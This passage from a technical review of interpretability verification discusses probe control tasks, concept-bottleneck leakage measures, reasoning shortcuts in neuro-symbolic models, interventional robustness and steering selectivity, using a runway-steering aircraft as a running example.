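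At one setting, the trained autoencoder and a version with a random decoder both reached an accuracy of 0.70, and a version with random encoder directions reached 0.65. Guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Unlike sampling noise, the random directions' correlation with sentiment would probably persist in new texts, because they are still applied to the activations of a trained language model. The match is evidence that the layer contains the information, but not that the autoencoder's latents are the units in which the model represents it.

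The team also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these came close to only three. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to happen in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The fixed-number type recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor substitute for comparing latents with labels, especially for rare concepts.

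### When the probe learns the label itself

When a verifier uses a probe instead of matching single latents, the probe's success may not show how well the encoder has organised the information. A camera image contains all the information about the aircraft's offset that any encoder could extract from it, so a large enough probe, trained on enough labelled images, could learn to estimate the offset from the raw pixels. It could also learn to do so from any latents that preserve the information in the image, even if they are poorly organised.

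In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own learning rather than from information in the latents. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the latents of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

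| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracies on the real tags were almost identical, but the large neural network could memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it predicted real ones. Shrinking it to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

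Selectivity separated ELMo from an untrained network more clearly than accuracy did. Linear probes reached 96.3% accuracy on a network with random weights and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, a difference too small to suggest that training had added much. Selectivity was 20.6 on the random network and 31.4 on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words, while those on ELMo had to use something the model had learned.

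Control tasks can misjudge a probe because the latents may contain the information needed to predict the random labels. Each label depends only on which word it belongs to, and a language model's latents usually identify the word. The method nevertheless assumes that any success must come from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, a 2022 paper, the prompting method reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By that measure it would be the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues therefore treat low selectivity as a sign that the result is ambiguous, not that the property is absent.

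A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying latents from one point in a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with latents from earlier points, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among latents from the same position, so that only knowing the position can help the probe. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one of the two models tested and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

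The same kind of control works for the runway shortcut in which the light indicates the side of the centreline. Shuffling the offset labels within each recording keeps the link between light and side but breaks the link between each image and its offset. An encoder that only detects the light would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### A defensible protocol

A verifier could combine these precautions as follows, with the runway as the example.

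1. Before looking at any latents, list the factors, the conditions that the check has to cover, and the largest acceptable error for each factor in its own units. For each style factor, also set the largest acceptable shift in a content latent.
2. Gather labelled images that include unusual combinations, such as a large offset with the aircraft pointing straight ahead. A simulator can draw offset and angle independently, which prevents their correlation from inflating MCC. Divide the images into one set for matching and another for scoring, and keep all frames of a recording in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
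3. On the matching set, pair each factor with a latent, or with a group of latents if one is not enough. Fit the conversion from latents to metres or degrees with the simplest function that works, and then leave both the pairing and the conversion unchanged.
4. On the scoring set, report the error for each factor separately, along with MCC, R² and *D*. An average can hide a failure, since nine perfect correlations and one of 0.5 give an MCC of 0.95. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found that R² and *D* needed about 500 samples to settle, while MCC often needed only 100.
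5. Repeat the whole procedure, including the matching, with labels shuffled within each recording and with an untrained encoder. If the method uses a probe, add a control task. The real scores should clearly exceed all of these.
6. For each labelled style factor, estimate how far it shifts each content latent when the true offset and angle stay fixed. Check that the 90% interval lies within the bounds from the first step, and look for curved effects as well as straight-line ones.
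7. Accept the encoder only if its errors and shifts are within the limits. Reject it if they are clearly outside, and gather more data if the intervals are too wide to tell.

The last step also needs a limit on how often large errors may occur. If none of 300 independent images has a large error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 images without a large error.

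## When a concept means something other than its label

The protocol can catch a latent that shifts with a labelled style factor, but the argument's fourth premise is stronger. It requires each latent to carry no information beyond the factor it is named after. Because of leakage, concept bottleneck models often violate this premise even when their concept predictions match the labels. If the training data have labels only for the final answers, a latent can stand for the wrong concept without causing any wrong answers.

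### How a soft score carries extra information

Many concept bottleneck models predict a yes-or-no concept as a number between 0 and 1, called a soft score, and pass that number to the head. A verifier who compares the score with a label usually rounds it first, so 0.65 and 0.95 both count as "yes". But the head receives the unrounded score, so its output can differ between the two.

Suppose a model that steers an aircraft along a runway has only one concept, "left of the centreline", and chooses one of four equally common commands: hard right, gentle right, gentle left and hard left. The concept's label determines which way to turn but not how sharply. An encoder trained on both the labels and the commands could output 0.95 for an aircraft far to the left, 0.65 for one slightly to the left, 0.35 for one slightly to the right and 0.05 for one far to the right. Every rounded score then matches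 its label and every command is correct, but the head is using the latent to get the aircraft's distance from the centreline, while the label covers only which side it is on.

Distance is at least related to the concept, but the encoder could use the same gap between 0.65 and 0.95 to represent something unrelated, such as the time of day, if pilots in the training data steered harder in the afternoon.

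### A measure of leakage

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure this leakage with a score called CTL, for concept-to-label leakage, where the "label" is the final answer. If *ĉ* is the predicted concept, *c* its true value and *y* the answer, the score for one concept is

CTL = max(0, I(*ĉ*; *y*)/H(*y*) − I(*c*; *y*)/H(*y*))

H(*y*) is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain it is before anything else is known. I(*c*; *y*) is the mutual information, or how much knowing *c* reduces that uncertainty. Four equally common commands have an entropy of 2 bits. The true concept halves the options, which provides 1 bit, while the soft scores identify the command exactly, which provides 2 bits. CTL is therefore 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5. If the model rounded its scores before passing them to the head, CTL would be 0, although concept accuracy is 100% in both cases.

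The score can miss leakage that matters to a verifier. It measures only information about the answer, so it would not detect a latent that shifts with shadows if shadows had nothing to do with the commands in the test images. Errors can also hide leakage, because a wrong concept prediction loses information about the answer, and leaked information can offset that loss. Published values are usually averages over all concepts, which can hide leakage in a single concept. In a model with 112 concepts, a CTL of 0.5 in one latent and 0 in the others averages to only 0.004.

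### Leakage in trained models

Alshami and colleagues compared six concept bottleneck models on three collections of photographs. Three were "hard", meaning the head receives only yes-or-no values. These leaked almost nothing, while the soft models consistently leaked more.

In one collection, PartImageNet, the 40 concepts are coarse parts such as "car body" and "fish tail", and the task is to tell 158 classes apart. A classifier that received the true yes-or-no concept labels got the class right about 12% of the time. The hard models reached 9–10%, but the soft models reached 71–75%, so most of their accuracy must have come from information that the labels do not contain. Concept accuracy did not reveal this, because it was 98% or 99% for all six models. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage on this collection but made little difference on the bird photographs.

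There was another mismatch in the bird collection, where the labels give every bird of a species the same attributes, even if a photograph hides some of them. Five of the six models predicted these labels with 95–96% accuracy. But when Alshami and colleagues tested the models on images edited to replace one attribute with another, the models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time. The latents seem to depend partly on the species, not only on the attribute they are named after.

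In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) had more control over the causes because they generated their own images of cartoon robots, using a known rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts. For one experiment, they deliberately used an incomplete concept list. It covered the six kinds of foot in the training images, but 40% of the test robots had other kinds.

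They compared the ordinary design with three variants. The concept embedding model represents each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single number. The probabilistic model represents each concept as a bell curve over several numbers. The energy-based model learns to detect concepts and predict the answer from a shared encoding of the image.

The team also ran a test that needs no labels. They rounded each model's concept predictions to yes or no and fed them back in. Rounding didn't change any concept's yes-or-no value, so a head that used only that value would have given the same answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received this treatment, and the change when the team fed in the true labels instead.

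| Model | CTL | Own predictions, rounded | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0523 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The CTL values come from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the table still shows that CTL does not measure what the head uses. The ordinary model had some leakage but lost no accuracy in the test, because its head was trained on true yes-or-no labels and so never learned to use anything else. The energy-based model lost accuracy despite having almost no leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the answer directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, so its concept predictions don't need to carry extra information. A verifier who relied on CTL would rate this model best, although its concepts play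 no part in its uncorrected answers.

When another model had chosen or labelled the concepts, even a plain bottleneck lost between 5 and 11 points in the rounding test, and true labels helped no more than the model's own predictions did. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models depend on leakage. Some of the loss might have a simpler cause, since a head that rarely received exact zeros and ones in training may handle them badly. The rounding test takes so little compute that it could be part of any check of a concept bottleneck model, but it can only suggest that the model depends on leakage.

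### Forcing each latent to carry only its concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The objective requires each latent to predict its concept but doesn't stop the latent from encoding other information. In the worst case, a latent could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

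Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the reverse requirement that the label must also predict the latent. For a yes-or-no concept, the target *t* is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training adds a penalty proportional to

γ(*z* − *t*)²

where γ sets the strength. If every aircraft left of the centreline has to produce a latent of 3, the latent cannot also show how far away the aircraft is. Training also adds random noise to the latents, which makes any small remaining differences hard for the head to use.

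To test the remedy, the three researchers left some known factors off the concept list and measured how much information about them the latents still contained. They trained one classifier to predict a missing factor from the concept labels alone, and another to predict it from the labels and the latents together. The second classifier's improvement over the first, as a percentage of the factor's entropy, measures the information the latents carry beyond the labels. The table gives this percentage for missing factors that help predict the answer, along with the answer's accuracy. The minimal models are those with the strongest penalty.

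| Images | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Rendered scenes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two simplest sets of images, the remedy removed all the extra information. Accuracy collapsed there because the listed concepts carry little information about the answer, and the ordinary models had been getting it from leaked information. On photographs, the remedy lowered accuracy by a few points and left much of the extra information in place, nearly all of it for the small photographs.

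Ordinary models also kept information that had no bearing on the answer. In the rendered scenes, knowing the latents removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing direction, even though concept accuracy was 100%. The minimal models kept none of this irrelevant information, even with the weakest penalty. CTL could not have detected it because it was unrelated to the answer.

Almudévar and colleagues report that their penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a point. But when Alshami and colleagues trained minimal models on the bird photographs, concept accuracy was only 72%, compared with about 96% in the original paper. The method may therefore need careful tuning.

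Rounding the scores is simpler, but it changes only what the head receives. In one of the hard models that Almudévar and colleagues tested, the latents before rounding held as much extra information as the ordinary model's (28.2% on the robot arm). Alshami and colleagues found near-zero leakage in hard models, which is compatible with this result because they measured the predictions and not the latents behind them. For a verifier who wants to know what can influence the answer, the rounded values are the ones to check, provided the head has no other input.

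### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, as it usually is. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal attributes, a model that uses only the listed concepts will be poor at recognising reptiles. A user then has to choose between an inaccurate model and one that also uses information from outside the list.

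The paper defines *benign leakage* for latents that divide into a part for the listed concepts and a residual *r*. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(*y*; *r* | *c*) ≈ I(*y*; *x* | *c*)

which means that once the true concepts *c* are known, the residual reveals as much about the answer as the whole image *x* does. The other condition, localisation, is that each concept's own contribution to the answer lies in the part of the latents that changes when someone corrects that concept. Correcting "has scales" should not erase the residual, and the residual should not contain a second copy of "has scales" that the correction leaves unchanged.

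To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the answer when every listed concept has its true value. The residual then has to supply whatever the true concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency if localisation already holds, and hypothesises that training also produces localisation because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first.

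The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with 22 concept latents and 500 unlabelled ones identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for a model designed to avoid leakage. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models' linear heads used the concepts, by listing the five latents with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two copies of the non-leaky model trained from different random seeds. Without the extra loss term, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the non-leaky one does.

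The largest weights do not show how much the other latents contribute. Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that the unlabelled latents determine many of the answers. The paper accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct the model's reasoning, but argues that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. That is a fair point about explanation, but verification is meant to catch errors, and an error in an unchecked latent can cause a wrong answer even if all 22 concepts are right.

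Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the risk that leaked information includes spurious correlations, arguing that all neural networks share this problem. But in Valentin's argument, the whole purpose of the check is to exclude spurious correlations. The robot results show how leaked information can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the concept embedding model's latents encoded the foot shape of robots with unlisted kinds of feet. A probe trained on those robots could read it almost perfectly, but probes trained on familiar kinds of feet were only 30–90% accurate on the new ones, depending on the run. The model's own head was also less accurate on unfamiliar feet, with 71–83% correct compared with about 90% for familiar ones.

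How much leakage is acceptable therefore depends on whether the concept list is complete. In the runway task, the required answer consists of the offset and the angle, which are also the content factors, so the list is complete by definition. Leakage cannot improve a correct estimate there and can only make it depend on something else. The 22 attributes used for bird identification are not a complete list in this sense, so a verifier could accept extra information as long as it stays in separate latents. The verifier could then replace those latents with their average values and count how many answers change, which would show how much the model depends on unchecked information.

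### Right answers from wrong concepts

All the models so far were trained with concept labels, which at least ensured that each latent predicted the right concept. Some neuro-symbolic systems are trained without them. These systems combine a neural network, which extracts concepts from the input, with a logical rule that derives the answer from those concepts. Since the concepts are already named in the rule, engineers may hope that training on correct final answers is enough to make the network extract the concepts the names refer to.

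*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a self-driving car to explain why this can fail. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data includes camera images and the correct decision for each, but no labels for pedestrians or red lights. The network could then learn to report a red light whenever it detects either one.

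| Actually present | Intended concepts | Shortcut | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Red light | Stop |

The decision is right in every row, so further training on decisions would not correct the concepts. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still yields correct answers.

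The shortcut becomes harmful when the rule changes. Suppose that in an emergency the car may pass a red light as long as there are no pedestrians. With the shortcut, the pedestrian latent is always "no", so the car would drive on towards a pedestrian. A proof that the car stops whenever the pedestrian latent is "yes" would be valid, but it would not protect anyone because the latent is never "yes".

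A check against labels can miss the problem if pedestrians are rare. For example, a test set might have 1,000 images, of which 500 show a clear road, 475 a red light and 25 a pedestrian without a red light. The red-light and pedestrian latents would each be wrong on 25 images, giving each an accuracy of 97.5%, even though the network had not found a single pedestrian. The protocol's error for each factor would reveal this only if the verifier also counted misses separately from false alarms.

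### Counting the shortcuts

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, give a formula for the number of shortcuts in a task. Let α be a map from the true concepts *v* to the predicted ones, and let β be the rule. A map gives perfect answers if

β(α(*v*)) = β(*v*)

for every combination *v* in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of such maps minus one, for the intended map that leaves every combination unchanged. The formula covers deterministic maps, which always send the same true combination to the same prediction.

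The driving task has four combinations of true concepts and four possible predictions for each, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps from true to predicted concepts. "Neither" must map to "neither", because any other prediction would make the car stop. The other three combinations can each map to any of the three that make the car stop. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that always give the right answer, of which 26 are shortcuts.

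The count also depends on which combinations occur in training. If no training image showed both a pedestrian and a red light, that combination could map to any of the four predictions, and the number of maps would rise to 36. In nine of these, the network predicts neither when both are present, so the car drives on.

Some of the usual scores would not reveal every shortcut. One of the 26 swaps the two names, so that the "pedestrian" latent detects red lights and the "red light" latent detects pedestrians. Each latent still follows exactly one factor, so the *D* score is perfect. MCC is also perfect, because it ignores the names when pairing latents with factors. When a model's latents already have names, a verifier has to compare each latent with the label of the same name.

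### When answers are enough to determine the concepts

Most concept bottleneck models have to learn the rule as well as the concepts. This creates more ways to go wrong, because an error in the concepts can cancel an error in the rule. For the driving task, 216 combinations of a concept map and a rule give perfect answers. Eight of them are correct apart from changes that are harmless if the rule compensates, such as swapping the two latents or using 0 for "present". Bortolotti and colleagues call the other 208 joint reasoning shortcuts.

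Their main theorem states when training on answers alone is safe. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, then every model that fits the answers perfectly has recovered both the concepts and the rule, up to those harmless changes. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The input always reveals the true concepts. A pedestrian hidden behind a van would break this assumption.
2. The true concepts determine the answer.
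3. The head gains nothing from hedging. If two combinations of concepts lead to different answers, splitting the probability between them must not make the head more confident than it would be about one of the two on its own.

The third assumption extends the result from deterministic maps to uncertain ones, which are mixtures of deterministic maps. It lets an engineer check whether the task is safe before training by counting a finite number of maps. The guarantee applies only to a model that perfectly fits all the combinations that occur, which a model trained on a limited sample may not do.

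Bortolotti and colleagues tested the theory with images of two handwritten digits. When the answer was the sum of the digits, there were no shortcuts. The same network read both digits, so to get 6 from two 3s it had to read each one as 3. A system given the correct rule scored 0.99 on the digits, where 1 is perfect. When the answer was only whether the sum was odd or even, the same system scored 0.99 on the answers but 0.43 on the digits. It could, for example, read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and get every answer right. Systems that had to learn the rule scored between 0.07 and 0.49 on the digits.

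### What the remedies cost

Every remedy for reasoning shortcuts rules out some of the maps. Repeating the count for the driving task, with its fixed rule, shows how many each remedy rules out.

| Addition to training | Maps with perfect answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Decisions only |
| Pedestrian labels | 4 | One extra label per image |
| Pedestrian and red-light labels | 1 | Two extra labels per image |
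| Decisions in emergencies | 4 | A second task with the same concepts |
| A separate detector for each concept | 1 | A way to divide the image |

Labelling both concepts rules out every shortcut, but this kind of training was meant to avoid the expense of those labels. Labelling only the pedestrians leaves three shortcuts. In all three, the red-light latent is wrong only in images with a pedestrian, where the car stops regardless of that latent's value.

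Training on several tasks helps because different rules expose different errors. If the car must stop in emergencies only for pedestrians, the correct decision in an emergency is a pedestrian label, so it rules out exactly the same maps as labelling pedestrians does. A third task that depended only on red lights would rule out the rest. Bortolotti and colleagues caution that it can be very hard to find enough different tasks that use the same concepts.

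Separate detectors appear to solve the problem without any labels, provided the pedestrian detector's output can depend only on pedestrians and the red-light detector's only on red lights. When an image contains only a pedestrian, the pedestrian detector must respond, because nothing else would stop the car. This works even when the rule has to be learned, since the only ambiguity left is whether each detector uses 1 or 0 for "present".

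Such detectors are difficult to build. Two handwritten digits are easy to separate, but one camera image contains both the pedestrian and the traffic light. An object detector could divide the image first, but deciding which piece to send to the pedestrian detector already requires recognising pedestrians. The training images must also show each concept without the other. If every pedestrian in them crossed in front of a red light, the pedestrian detector could fail to detect any of them and the car would still stop for the red light every time. Separation also does not help with every rule. In the odd-or-even task, the network processed each digit separately and still learned shortcuts.

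Other remedies need no labels. They reward the network for reconstructing the image from its concepts, for using all the possible concept values, or for giving the same concepts to distorted copies of an image. In the odd-or-even task, the last remedy kept the network from merging different digits into one, but none of the three made the predicted digits match the true ones.

Even complete concept labels may not be enough when the model also learns the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the odd-or-even task without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. With labels for every digit in training, the model scored 0.97 on familiar kinds of pairs but 0.40 on the new ones. The score on the new pairs rose to 0.97 when the team also trained the head directly on true digits and their answers. But when they bypassed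 the encoder and gave that head the true digits of the new pairs, it scored 0.69 on average, with large differences between runs. A verifier who checked the digit latents against their labels would still not know what rule the head applied to them.

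## Testing latents by changing inputs and internal states

A latent can match its label without depending on the labelled factor. In the runway recordings, for example, a latent that tracks the light can match the offset label when the light varies with the offset. Even a latent that does depend on the offset may not affect the steering, because the later layers may get the offset from somewhere else.

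A verifier can test whether a latent responds to a factor by changing that factor in the input, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the latent changes. Testing whether the model uses the latent requires changing the latent itself and observing the output. The argument's fifth premise, that the rest of the network uses each latent as labelled, needs this second test.

### Changing one factor at a time

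In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) applied the idea of changing factors to measuring disentanglement. Their *interventional robustness score* measures how far a latent moves when its own factor stays fixed and the other factors change. The calculation for the offset latent goes as follows.

1. Fix the offset and average the latent over all settings of the other factors.
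2. Set the other factors to particular values, such as noon on a wet runway, and measure how far the latent is from that average. Keep the largest distance found for any setting.
3. Repeat this for other offsets and average the largest distances. Call the result *M*.
4. Let *N* be the furthest the latent ever gets from its overall average when all the factors can vary. The score is 1 − *M*/*N*.

A score of 1 means that no other factor moves the latent. Suppose the latent equals the true offset, except that it is 5 metres higher in the 1% of images that show a runway intersection. If offsets are evenly spread over the 20-metre range, the latent's correlation with the offset is 0.996. But an intersection puts the latent 4.95 metres from its average at that offset, and the latent is at most 14.95 metres from its overall average. The score is therefore 1 − 4.95/14.95, or 0.67.

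The score is much less sensitive to small, frequent shifts. If a shadow in half the images moves the latent by 20 centimetres, the score is 0.99, because the calculation divides the shift by the latent's whole range. A verifier who cares about shifts of that size should measure them in metres.

Suter and colleagues also explain when one can calculate the score from existing recordings. In their example, a robot learns from 3D-printed objects, and the printer makes certain shapes mostly in certain colours. Comparing red objects with blue ones would confuse the effect of colour with that of shape. Comparing objects that differ only in colour avoids this, as long as the labels cover every factor and no factor causes another. Recordings of a well-steered aircraft contain few such matches, so a simulator would be more practical.

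In the experiments, five kinds of variational autoencoder each learned ten latents from images of simple shapes. Latents that scored well on older measures usually scored well on robustness too. One exception followed the size of the shape almost linearly on average and was in the top 18% on a measure similar to the *D* score. But it was in the bottom 4% for robustness, because moving or rotating the shape also changed it considerably.

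### Edited photographs

An image generator can edit an existing photograph when the scene itself can't be rearranged. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used such edits to test sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs with labelled attributes, such as breast pattern, and photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

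They first matched latents to labels. They counted a latent as "on" if its value was above zero, and compared it with each attribute using the F1 score, which is high only if most images that turn the latent on have the attribute and most images with the attribute turn it on. To allow for feature splitting, they also matched each attribute to a group of up to three latents, counting the group as on if any member was on. To build a group, they picked the best latent, set aside the images it covered, and then looked for the latent that best covered the rest. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents did.

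The team then made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For birds, the generator might replace a plain breast with a spotted one while keeping the same bird, pose and background. For everyday scenes, it removed every instance of one object, such as an umbrella. The team checked the edits with a classifier and then by eye. The *perturbation score* is

score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

where Δ is the share of pairs in which the edit turns the matched group on, minus the share in which it turns the group off. Suppose the edit turns the "spotted" group on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, while it turns the "plain" group off in 30% and on in 5%. The two differences are 0.35 and −0.25, and the score is 0.60. A perfect score is 2 for birds and 1 for everyday scenes, where edits only remove things.

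As a control, the team ran the same tests on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. The untrained autoencoder still matched the labels to some extent, and more latents improved the match by giving more to choose from. But its perturbation score was near zero in both collections, so a chance match tends to disappear when someone changes the attribute itself. Three measures from earlier work were less reliable. One barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, another failed to distinguish them on the bird photographs, and the third gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained one.

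Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained autoencoder's matching score from the trained ones' scores, so that larger autoencoders would not score higher by chance. Even so, a higher matching score did not always come with a higher perturbation score. For the autoencoder type that allows a fixed number of active latents per image, the matching score with CLIP's bird labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the perturbation score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the matching score improved with size for all four types before levelling off, while the perturbation score fell at the largest sizes for three of them.

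One possible reason is that a larger autoencoder has more latents that follow something correlated with the attribute, such as the bird's species. The pattern did not hold for two types on the bird photographs, where the two scores rose and fell together. The team recommends autoencoders of moderate size.

A latent can get a low perturbation score even if it tracks the right feature. A small edit to a bird's breast may barely change CLIP's representation of the image, or the latent could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and still count as on. Even a perfect score would show only how the latent responds to the image, not how later computation uses it.

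### Steering one concept and moving several

*Steering* means setting a latent to a chosen value while the model runs, to see what changes. Mueller and colleagues combined steering with the usual comparison against labels in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used 382,459 generated sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often in the training sentences.

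The comparison with labels showed the high modularity and low completeness described earlier. The MCC of probes trained on labels stayed roughly constant until the correlation between two concepts exceeded 0.5. Public autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as those trained on the generated sentences.

From these scores, the team predicted that steering a latent would affect only its own concept. Since each concept was spread over several latents, they expected any failures to come from steering too little of the concept to change it. For each concept value, such as "science", they chose the latent that correlated best with it and set that latent to five times its highest value in the training data. They converted the latents back into activations and added the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, so that only the steering could change the model's behaviour. A probe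 on the model's final layer then measured the change in every concept value's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the value's probability.

Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in value *j* caused by steering the latent for value *i*. The latent's *selectivity* is

*S*ᵢ = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

where the sum covers only values of the other concepts. For "science", it leaves out all subject areas and includes the values of voice, tense and sentiment. Since the intended effect is not part of the sum, the score can exceed 1. At exactly 1, the intended effect is as large as all the side effects combined. The table gives the results when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in training.

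| Autoencoder | Pythia, mean | Pythia, best | Gemma, mean | Gemma, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Fixed number of active latents | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Trained on differences between texts | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. When the target is a subject area, the other three concepts have seven values between them, so the average side effect would be more than half as large as the intended one. The team's prediction was therefore wrong, because steering raised the target concept but also changed concepts that the latent did not appear to represent. A related score, which measures whether a concept responds only to its own latent, was also low, averaging between 0.24 and 0.60 for the same six combinations.

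The team also steered two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. This is compatible with the low selectivity, because effects can add up even when each latent affects more than one concept. For example, steering the "science" latent might raise the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, while steering the "positive" latent raises them by 0.5 and 3. Steering both would then raise them by 2.5 and 4.

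| Steered latent | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Science" | 2 | 1 |
| "Positive" | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both | 2.5 | 4 |

The effects add perfectly even though each latent changes both concepts, because any linear relationship between latents and concepts is additive. Steering is selective only if each latent has no effect on any concept except its own. Additivity lets a verifier predict the effect of changing several latents together from tests of each one alone, but it does not show that a latent affects only the concept it is named after.

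Mueller and colleagues suggest that the latents that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output, as earlier research had found. The *D* score tests only detection. Such a difference would also fit AlignSAE's swap experiment, in which reserved latents that matched their labels perfectly often failed to change the answer. The steering evidence is limited because the effects were measured with a probe, not by reading the text that the models would have written.

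### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Steering a latent requires someone to choose its value. An *interchange intervention* instead takes the value from another input. For example, one could copy the offset latent from an image of an aircraft three metres left of the centreline into the network's run on an image of an aircraft at the centre. The network's steering command should then be correct for an aircraft three metres left of the centreline at the second aircraft's angle.

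*Causal abstraction* extends this test from a single latent to a whole algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing parts of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variables in the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes two variables, *B*₁ for whether the first pair matches and *B*₂ for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if they are equal.

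A simplified version of their network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and four neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

It computes *y* = |(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₃ + *h*₄)| and answers "yes" if *y* is 0. The hypothesis is that *h*₁ and *h*₂ together represent *B*₁, and that *h*₃ and *h*₄ represent *B*₂.

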